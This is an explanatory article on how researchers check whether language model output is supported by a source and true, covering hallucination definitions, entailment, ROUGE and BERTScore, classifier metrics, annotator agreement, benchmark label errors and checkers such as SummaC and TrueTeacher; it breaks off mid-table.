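# Checking whether language model statements are correct and supported by sources

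## What it means for a statement to be supported or correct

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of text, that answers questions, summarises documents and writes prose on request. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far, and one token, usually a likely one, is added to the text. This process does not include checking the text against a document or the world. The model can therefore write a fluent sentence that is false, and even when it has the right document, it can write something the document does not contain. Researchers have built many methods for finding such statements, some relying on human readers and some on software.

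An evaluator can check a statement against a particular text or against the facts about the world. The text, called the *source*, might be a supplied document, a web page found by a search, or a known answer. A statement is *grounded* if the source supports it; researchers also call this property faithfulness or factual consistency. *Factuality* means that the statement is true of the world, regardless of what any given text contains. When the source is good, a statement usually has both properties or neither, but it may have only one when the source is wrong or incomplete.

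Suppose a model receives this invented passage: "Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower. The tower opened to the public in 1899." The first sentence is correct. The second gives a date ten years too late, since the tower opened on 15 May 1889, the anniversary that DW's *Happy Birthday, Eiffel Tower!* marks. The model then writes an answer containing four claims, where a claim is one checkable statement.

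| Claim in the answer | Relevant content of the passage | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built the tower | the same statement | yes | yes |
| It opened in 1899 | the same statement | yes | no |
| It stands in Paris | none | no | yes |
| The national government owns it | none | no | no, the City of Paris does |

Groundedness and factuality are both 2 out of 4, but only the first claim counts towards both. If the model had silently corrected the date to 1889, factuality would have risen to 3 out of 4 and groundedness would have fallen to 1 out of 4. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a document has the wrong title for a pop album. A model that repeats the title is faithful to the source but factually wrong, and correcting it does the reverse. Which behaviour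 is better depends on the task. A lawyer who wants to know the terms of a contract needs its mistakes reproduced, while a tourist needs the real date.

The corrected date and the Paris claim are both ungrounded. The passage *contradicts* the date because it rules out 1889, but it has no bearing on Paris, so that claim is merely *unsupported*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a news article reporting that the first Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the article, and one that adds a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is unsupported. If a source contradicts a claim, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas a source and a claim it doesn't address may both be right.

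How often an unsupported claim turns out to be true depends heavily on who wrote it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark any words that the article did not support. For each of four summarisation systems, all three annotators marked at least one word in 73% to 79% of the summaries. The figure for the journalists' own summaries was 77%, because the opening sentence of a BBC story often carries details that the rest of the story does not repeat. The team presumed that the journalists' additions were true without checking them, but it checked the systems' additions and found that over 90% were wrong. A lack of support was therefore strong evidence of error in the systems' summaries but very weak evidence of error in the journalists'. One of the systems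 had first trained on a large body of general text, and it added true material more often than a system without that training (6.6% against 2.2%). Modern models have trained on far more text than these older systems, so they are presumably closer to the journalists in how often their unsupported claims are true.

### Conflicting uses of "hallucination" and "factual"

The literature calls these failures *hallucination* but uses the word inconsistently. Ji and colleagues define it as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and treat faithfulness as its opposite. They also describe a disagreement over the word "factual". Maynez's team measures facts against world knowledge, whereas Dong and colleagues measure them against the source, so they use "factual" to mean grounded. Ji and colleagues side with Maynez's team, but many others do not. For example, *Asking and Answering Questions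 to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the article, whether or not the article is true.

Later papers changed the definition of hallucination. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) include conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with established facts, as well as anything that nobody can verify. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that factuality is separate from hallucination, which they define as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. If a model reads a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where the document puts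 them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were held there.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the source lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might not. The paper proposes that every evaluation state its reference (a document, a database, the world), what the model could see of it, and which body of information takes precedence in a conflict. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it is false relative to that reference. If the reference doesn't settle whether the claim is true, the claim is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination.

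These definitions give different totals for the Eiffel answer. Under Ji's definition, the answer has two hallucinations, the Paris claim and the ownership claim. Under Zhang's, it arguably has three, because the 1899 date conflicts with established fact. Under Liu's, it has two if the reference is the world (the date and the owner) and none if the reference is the passage, because the passage contradicts nothing in the answer. A reported "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the evaluator used.

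The terms for types of hallucination have also changed meaning. Ji and colleagues use "extrinsic" hallucination to mean a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, while Bang and colleagues use it to mean a statement inconsistent with the training data. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are harder to misread.

### Entailment

"Supports" needs a more precise definition before people can label it consistently or automate the check. Most researchers borrow one from textual entailment, an older problem in language processing. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the usual definition, that one text *entails* another if a typical human reader of the first would infer that the second is "most likely true". Near-certain inferences count, and readers may use common knowledge. For example, a text about the president of a country entails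 that this person is a citizen of it. Entailment is directional, so "opened in 1899" entails "opened in the 1890s" but not the reverse.

The standard task is to label a pair of texts as *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*. The label is *entailment* if the second text follows from the first. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), two women hugging each other entails that they are showing affection. The label is *contradiction* if the negation of the second text follows from the first, and *neutral* otherwise. The three labels correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. Many checkers, meaning automatic methods that label or score claims in this way, merge contradicted and unsupported claims into a single "not supported" label.

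*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world where the whole text is true, once the meanings of the words are fixed. The paper calls the everyday version "entailment by democracy, so to speak". The two differ even in ordinary cases such as the Eiffel passage. Most readers would accept from it that the tower was standing on 1 January 1900, but the strict definition does not allow that inference, because the passage is also true in a possible world where the tower fell down in December 1899.

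The everyday definition also has a weakness. Nearly every reader knows where the Eiffel Tower is, so a generous labeller could accept the Paris claim as common knowledge even though the passage provides no support for it. The table above marks the claim as unsupported, on the view that a groundedness check is pointless unless the source provides some of the support. Other people would disagree, so the instructions for annotators have to specify how much common knowledge they may use. Under either definition, the first text doesn't have to be true to entail the second, which is why the 1899 claim passes.

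### Why shared words are a poor guide

A much quicker test is to count the words two texts share. ROUGE, the standard family of scores for summaries, compares a summary with a reference text, normally a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each score combines the share of the reference that appears in the summary with the share of the summary that appears in the reference.

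A summary can share most of its words with its source and still contradict it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentences "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and "I am not writing ...". If the first is the source and the second its summary, all seven words of the source appear in the eight-word summary, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8), or 0.93 out of 1. ROUGE-L is also 0.93, and ROUGE-2 is 0.77. An accurate paraphrase such as "The author is drafting an article in Vancouver" shares only two words with the source and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.27, so ranking the two summaries by overlap would put the false one first.

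BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by numerical representations of their meaning instead of their spelling. This helps it recognize the paraphrase but does little to help it detect the "not". In Wang's tests on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation with human judgments of consistency (where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect) was 0.18 for ROUGE-2 and 0.28 for BERTScore. On BBC summaries, it was 0.09 for ROUGE-2 and 0.03 for BERTScore. The team's own method generates questions from the summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. Its correlation was 0.55 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.17 on the BBC summaries.

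Entailment did better on the BBC material. Maynez and colleagues found that scores from a model trained to recognise entailment had a correlation of 0.43 with human labels of faithfulness, against 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE scores. The same entailment scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with human labels of truth, roughly as one should expect, since the method checks summaries only against the article. When the team used entailment to pick the best of four candidate summaries, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% (the best single system) to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell. A summary that copies the article's first sentence always passes an entailment test, however useless it is, so Maynez's team advises pairing entailment with a score like ROUGE. Overlap can still indicate whether a summary covers the right material, but it fails as a test for false statements. *Consistency Evaluation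 of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports the same failure for both ROUGE and BERTScore on the output of large language models.

### Measuring how good a checker is

Checkers also make mistakes, so researchers test them on claims that people have already labelled and summarize the results as a score. The choice of metric can change which checker looks better.

Imagine 100 claims, of which the source supports 80. Checker A accepts everything. Checker B flags 31 claims as unsupported, and is right about 15 of them; it misses the other 5 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 16 supported ones. *Accuracy*, the share of all claims that a checker labels correctly, is 80% for A and 79% for B. By this measure the checker that does nothing wins. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) calls this the "accuracy paradox". The usual alternatives are these:

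- *Precision*: of the claims that a checker puts in a class, the share that belong there. For B and the class "unsupported", 15/31.
- *Recall*: of the claims that belong in a class, the share that the checker puts there. For B and "unsupported", 15/20.
- *F1*: the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.
- *Macro-F1*: the plain average of the F1 for "supported" and the F1 for "unsupported".
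- *Balanced accuracy*: the average of the recalls for the two classes. For A it is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%.
- *Cohen's kappa*: agreement beyond chance, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Measure | A: accepts everything | B: flags 31, 15 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Precision, unsupported class | undefined (no flags) | 0.48 |
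| Recall, unsupported class | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| F1, unsupported class | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| F1, supported class | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The two F1 rows show that a researcher who computes F1 for the supported class will again prefer the useless checker. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a set of predictions whose F1 is 0.73 or 0.98 depending on which class is called positive, so an F1 reported without its class is nearly impossible to interpret. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, avoids that choice. However, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), some researchers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

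Balanced accuracy is the accuracy that the checker would reach if both classes were equally common, as Opitz also derives. If the mix of claims changes but the checker's recall in each class does not, balanced accuracy stays the same while precision changes. For example, if checker B has the same recalls as before but checks 2,000 claims of which only 100 are unsupported, it catches 75 of the 100 and wrongly flags 380 of the rest. Its precision drops from 0.48 to 0.16, while its balanced accuracy remains 0.78. Precision is the more important figure for someone who must read every flagged claim.

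Many checkers output a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the cut-off. *ROC-AUC* measures how well such a checker ranks claims, without needing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same scores can give a different ROC-AUC depending on whether "bad" means unsupported or false. Suppose a checker gives the four Eiffel claims suspicion scores of 0.1 (the builder), 0.3 (the date), 0.2 (Paris) and 0.9 (the owner). If "bad" means unsupported, the bad claims are Paris and the owner, three of the four bad-good pairs are in the right order, and ROC-AUC is 0.75. If "bad" means false, the bad claims are the date and the owner, all four pairs are in the right order, and ROC-AUC is 1.

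*AUC-PR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages a checker's precision as one works down its ranking of claims from the most suspicious. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out that a checker that gives every claim the same score gets an AUC-PR equal to the share of bad claims, the *base rate*. An AUC-PR of 0.35 is therefore worse than a constant score would get when half the claims are bad, but far better when 1% are. Baygin and colleagues kept each class's score distribution the same across two test sets and changed only the share of bad cases, from 50% to 1%. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.87, while AUC-PR fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead people when good claims far outnumber bad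 ones, because a false-alarm rate that looks small can still mean many false alarms.

Kappa can be used to evaluate people as well as checkers, since the formula treats the two sets of labels as the work of two annotators. It corrects for the chance agreement that skewed labels produce. Two people who each accept 90% of claims at random will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be about zero. This correction can also make kappa differ between collections with the same raw agreement. Baygin's team shows two tables with 85% agreement, where kappa is 0.70 for evenly split labels and 0.32 for skewed ones. A kappa from a collection where nearly every claim is supported therefore can't be compared directly with one from an evenly split collection.

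## How people label support, and how often they agree

All these scores treat the labels as correct. The labels usually come from people who read a source and a statement and decide whether the source supports the statement. These people often disagree with each other.

In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators in two pilot rounds. The annotators' agreement on which words were unsupported was between 0.67 and 0.73 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They also judged whether the summaries with unsupported words were true, which they could check by searching the web, and kappa for those judgments was between 0.88 and 0.91. The annotators therefore agreed more about truth than about support, perhaps partly because highlighting words leaves more room for disagreement than giving one verdict on a whole summary. They may also have agreed more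 about truth because a web search can show whether someone was ever an MP, but not how much a reader may infer from an article.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard procedure called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement passes if a "generic hearer" would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]". The annotator has to read the statement in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports this claim, although the reader has to calculate his age from the two dates.

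The procedure has three steps:

1. The annotator sees the statement and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of it is understandable. "It is the best team in the NBA" fails as a reply to a question about how many championships Michael Jordan won, because nobody can tell what "it" is.
2. If the statement passes, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the statement. A single unsupported detail fails the whole statement.
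3. Five annotators judge each item, and the majority decides. They can also flag items they cannot judge, for example because the text is garbled or the source requires expert knowledge.

Rashkin's team hides the source in step 1 because annotators who can see it tend to use it to fill the gaps in a vague statement. The instructions for step 2 are strict, so if the source says the New York subway opened in 1904, the answer "late 1904" fails. Annotators must also ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant to the question, so AIS measures only groundedness.

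Nine paid full-time annotators applied AIS to dialogue, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a statement was supported 88% to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 on news summaries to 0.79 on one of the dialogue collections. As expected, annotators found far more of a question-answering model's understandable answers attributable when it was given the relevant document (about 87%) than when it was not (22% to 25%).

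The annotators agreed less with experts than with each other. The experts, two of the paper's authors, labelled 50 news summaries and 50 dialogue answers, first separately and then by discussion. On support, alpha between the annotators and the experts was 0.61 for the summaries and 0.54 for the answers, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 among the annotators. On whether the summaries were understandable, alpha with the experts was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts were usually stricter. The annotators had all received the same training, so their agreement with each other may partly reflect a shared leniency.

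### Experts on hard summaries

Experts also disagree on hard cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from hard cases on the public hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, an AI company. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten language models and called a summary "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed passages with noisy text, which left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

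Eleven annotators highlighted suspect phrases and gave each phrase one of four labels. Most of the annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations, which here means departures from the passage.

- *Questionable*: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- *Benign*: it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or welcome it.
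- *Unwanted, intrinsic*: the passage contradicts it.
- *Unwanted, extrinsic*: the passage does not support it, and it is not true either.

These labels combine groundedness with truth and the reader's preferences. For example, the silently corrected Eiffel Tower date is benign if the reader welcomes the correction, but intrinsic if the reader wanted the passage reported as written.

The annotators first worked alone, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements but could keep their original view. Alpha rose to 0.75 on the fully consistent and unwanted classes, but only 0.58 with three classes (consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted). Since these figures were measured after discussion, they can't be compared directly with the AIS figures, which come from people working independently.

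Detectors of the time scored close to the 50% balanced accuracy that accepting every summary would get. When Bao's team counted questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated, scores ranged from 45% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) to 58% (GPT-4-Turbo). This is partly because of how the summaries were selected. If five detectors split three to two on a yes-or-no question, at least two of them are wrong, so a collection with many such splits lowers their scores. Bao's team warns that its rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries.

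### Where careful readers differ

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 159 ambiguous items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and sorted them by the main cause of the ambiguity. Their categories covered all but 2.5% of the items.

| Cause | Share | What the source contains | Statement to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 38% | A profile of a fashion photographer called "Richardson" | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer |
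| Vague wording | 30% | A betting company deletes a tweet and calls it a joke that meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | A table of a language's consonants that includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numbers | 10% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Written rules can settle some of these cases. For example, the instructions could allow rounding when the statement says "around", or require a full name in the source. Without a rule, annotators have to decide for themselves. In the AIS study, three of five annotators rejected an answer about Ann Veneman because the document called her only "Veneman" and "she". But annotators accepted a similar answer about John Mayer, which the experts rejected, even though the relevant sentence of the document called him only "Mayer".

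Rules about outside knowledge are harder to write, because nobody can list everything a reader may be assumed to know. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise the "generic hearer" of AIS for this reason. In one of their examples, the source states that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary changes this to winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call that a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call it an addition.

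One solution is a separate label, *Out-Dependent*, for a sentence that follows from the source plus outside knowledge but not from the source alone. The annotator has to cite a web page that supplies the missing fact. Another label, *Ambiguous*, is for a sentence that can be read in ways that deserve different labels, and the annotator records all of those labels. Among 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, about 15% were unfaithful, 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. The unsupported rate on these summaries would therefore be about 24% under a benchmark that doesn't allow outside knowledge, and about 15% under one that does.

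Ding's team also rechecked some FaithBench labels. One passage says that this is the Booker Prize's 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators accepted the summary, although the passage alone does not give the year. Another passage describes a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record, and the summary credits the record to a golfer who hit two of them. One of four annotators had called this benign and two questionable. Ding's team calls it fabricated because the passage is clear about what the record was, so the apparent grey area came from misreading the passage.

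### Wrong labels and their effect on rankings

Seo's team wanted to find out how many benchmark labels were wrong or debatable without rereading every item. They started with 1,749 items, mostly from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 existing datasets. Four language models judged each item, and whenever a model's verdict differed from the human label, another model checked whether the reasoning behind it was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 items. Two of the paper's authors read each one, at about four minutes per item, and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

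Seo's team concluded that 117 of the original labels were wrong (6.7% of the 1,749 items) and that 159 items were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. An objection that passed the filter was therefore justified, or at least arguable, 80% of the time. The team members agreed with each other on only 52% of the items in their first pass, and had to recheck many of them to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. They warn against applying the combined 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous items to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out vague statements and balanced the labels, and they inspected only the items that the models had flagged.

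The team then scored nine checkers before and after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth.

| Checker | Macro-F1 before (rank) | Macro-F1 after (rank) | Macro-F1 on ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
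| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

Random labelling mistakes should not systematically change how checkers rank. Suppose a share *e* of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, and a checker's true accuracy is *a*. The checker gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, which equals *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 6.7%, a perfect checker scores 93.3% and a 90% checker scores 84.6%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same, apart from luck in a small sample. The order changes systematically only if the mistakes favour some checkers over others.

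That seems to have happened here. After the clean-up, the number of items labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly even though the ambiguous items had been removed. The original labels tended to be stricter than the authors' judgments. MiniCheck is also strict. It accepted 56% of the ambiguous items, while o1 accepted more than 80%, so the old labels suited MiniCheck better.

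The scores on the ambiguous items need more caution. On these, o1 got a macro-F1 of 9.4, while random guessing would get around 50. Seo's team suspects that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, but the way the items were selected is probably a larger factor. An item could enter this set only if at least one of four strong models disagreed with its original label, so any model that reasons like those four will look wrong on most of it. The corrections have the same bias, because nobody looked for mistakes where all four models agreed with the label. The team left the four models out of its ranking for this reason, but o1 may resemble them more than MiniCheck does. The benchmarks probably inflated MiniCheck's advantage before the clean-up, though the corrected ranking may overstate its fall.

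Ding's team used a similar search to check its own labels, using disagreements with five models, including GPT-5, to choose which labels to review. GPT-5 then scored highest in the team's test of detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on the clear-cut sentences, or 83.6% when it could consult web pages. People made the final decision on every label, but the search would have missed any mistake that all five models shared with the annotators. Using models this way makes labelling cheaper, but the same models should not then be tested on those labels.

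Human labels can also be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but most benchmarks ask annotators for a single verdict on the whole text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested in *Averaging Bias* whether annotators apply this definition. They had five language models label every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), and compared the human verdict with the minimum and the mean of those labels. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

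On AggreFact-Other, a mix of datasets that is one of the four collections, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. On two other collections, this was true for three of the five. The fourth, HaluEval, gave the clearest result, but it is poor evidence about people because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. The correlations are also indirect evidence, since one false alarm by a model changes the minimum more than the mean. The team measured the models' error rates by hand and argued that they were too low to explain the pattern.

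A manual review gives more direct evidence. In 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled "faithful", depending on the collection, all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. An annotator reread a sample of these summaries and found that, leaving out HaluEval, 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. A checker that catches these errors gets a lower score, so higher agreement with human labels does not always mean a better checker. Labelling each sentence separately would reduce the problem, although the team also found unsupported details inside sentences that people had accepted.

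Some benchmarks use software instead of people to label answers. In question answering, developers often mark a model's answer as correct if it shares enough words with a short reference answer, for example if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3 or 0.5. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules measure whether the reference supports the answer, even when the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the answer is true. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Champ de Mars", the added detail is true but the reference doesn't support it.

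Valjakka's team had people label 900 answers for truth, and two annotators who independently labelled 300 of them reached a kappa of 0.81. All the automatic methods agreed with the main annotator substantially less. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the prompt asked the judge whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. Part of the disagreement therefore came from asking the judges about support when the annotators had labelled truth.

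### One label or several

Most benchmarks reduce the annotators' votes to one "gold" label per item. This is practical because balanced accuracy and F1 are calculated from definite labels, and a user deciding whether to publish a sentence needs a definite answer. Much disagreement also comes from carelessness. If three annotators each slip at random on 10% of perfectly clear items, their votes will split on 27% of them (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). Treating every split vote as a sign of real ambiguity would therefore preserve a lot of noise.

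A single label also hides how much annotators disagreed. The AIS annotators rejected the Veneman answer by three votes to two. They unanimously rejected an answer about the band The Verve that merely repeated an earlier turn of the conversation and had no basis in the document. A majority vote gives both answers the same label, so a checker is penalized equally for accepting either one. Rashkin's team concludes that the "ground truth is ambiguous" in cases like the Veneman answer and compares annotators to journalists and judges, who may legitimately disagree. In Seo's data, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also agreed less often on ambiguous items (69%) than on clear ones (85%).

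Benchmark designers can drop the disputed items, as Seo's team did for its main ranking. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the test no longer covers some cases that occur in real use. Ding's team instead ranks its labels from contradicted to explicitly supported, with Ambiguous and Out-Dependent in between. It takes every pair of sentences with different labels and counts an error if the checker ranks them the wrong way round, or half an error if it gives both the same verdict. The best system, GPT-5 with web pages, had a loss of 32%, where 0% is perfect and guessing gets 50%. But the team reduced every checker's output to "faithful" or "unfaithful", which forces many ties, so even an excellent checker could not get close to 0%.

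It is better to publish each annotator's label and reasons, along with the rule that produces the gold label, because readers can't recover the individual votes from a majority label. The reasons matter because two or three votes are too few to distinguish a mistake from a real ambiguity. Seo's annotators had to say what was debatable, and Ding's had to cite the outside fact they relied on, so readers can check whether the disagreement was justified.

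## Small models trained to compare a claim with a document

Human annotators are too slow to check everything a language model writes, so researchers have looked for software that can compare its claims with a source document. Entailment models were an obvious candidate. Maynez's team got useful results from one on single-sentence BBC summaries, but other early tests went badly. One group found that an off-the-shelf entailment model distinguished supported summaries from unsupported ones with only 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group used entailment scores to choose between candidate summaries and ended up with more errors than before.

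### Comparing sentence by sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed the length of the input. Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a news article often has 30 or more. In one of the team's examples, a summary has three sentences and the article supports only the first two. When the model received the whole article and the whole summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of one article sentence and one summary sentence:

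| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of the method keeps the highest score in each column, which is the best support any one article sentence provides. It then averages these scores to get 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. One misjudged pair can set the maximum, so the team also built a version that uses the whole column. It counts the scores in each of 50 equal ranges and learns a weight for each range from 10,000 artificial examples.

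The trained version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of news summaries. The simple version reached 72.1%, and an entailment model that read whole documents reached 61.3%. The best earlier method, which generates questions and compares answers, reached 69.4% and was about 19 times slower.

Better training data helped as much as splitting texts into sentences. With an entailment model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the simple method scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, it scored 72.1% on both. VitaminC contains claims that people wrote to agree with one version of a Wikipedia passage and conflict with an edited version. The older models' training data probably included too few cases where a small change in the source reverses the answer.

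Comparing single sentences can also fail when a claim combines facts from two article sentences, because neither sentence alone entails the claim. Averaging the sentence scores can also hide an error. A summary with nine sentences that score 0.98 and one invented sentence that scores 0.04 still averages 0.89.

*TRUE* (2022), by Honovich and colleagues, compared 12 methods on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims, all converted to yes-or-no labels. The scores given here are average ROC-AUC, out of 100. T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored highest at 81.5. It read each source whole and had been trained on ANLI, a collection of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing models. A smaller T5 with the same training scored 76.8, so size helped too. Simple SummaC scored 81.4, a question-and-answer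 method 80.7, and the fourth-best method 72.2.

All three leading methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 words, even SummaC, which is designed for long texts. The methods made different mistakes, and averaging their scores raised ROC-AUC to 86.0.

### TrueTeacher: training on real summarizers' errors

To do better on summaries, a model needs many labeled summaries, and human labels are expensive. Several teams have produced artificial examples by altering accurate text. For example, FactCC takes sentences from an article and negates them or swaps their names and numbers. DocNLI replaces words in summaries that people wrote. FactEdit and Falsesum blank out phrases in such summaries and have a model fill the gaps with something else.

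Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, collected errors that summarizers make on their own. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained five T5 models, from T5-small to T5-11B, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
2. Each model summarized articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which produced about 1.4 million summaries.
3. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not. This model is the "teacher".

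Using summarizers of different sizes gave a mix of crude and subtle errors:

| Summarizer | Labelled consistent | Labelled inconsistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |

The "student", another T5-11B, was trained on these labelled summaries and ANLI. Its average ROC-AUC on the five summarization datasets in TRUE was 87.8. The same model trained on ANLI alone scored 82.7, and the teacher, about 50 times larger, scored 84.9. The best earlier single model, from *WeCheck* (2022), was trained on labels pooled from other checkers and scored 83.0.

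Gekhman's team then compared the sources of training data directly. Each method supplied 100,000 examples based on CNN and Daily Mail articles, split equally between the two labels, and the team added ANLI to each set. The "unfamiliar" test sets use BBC articles.

| Training data for T5-11B | Familiar news sources | Unfamiliar news source | Five TRUE datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
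| FactEdit + ANLI | 83.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| DocNLI + ANLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| FactCC + ANLI | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
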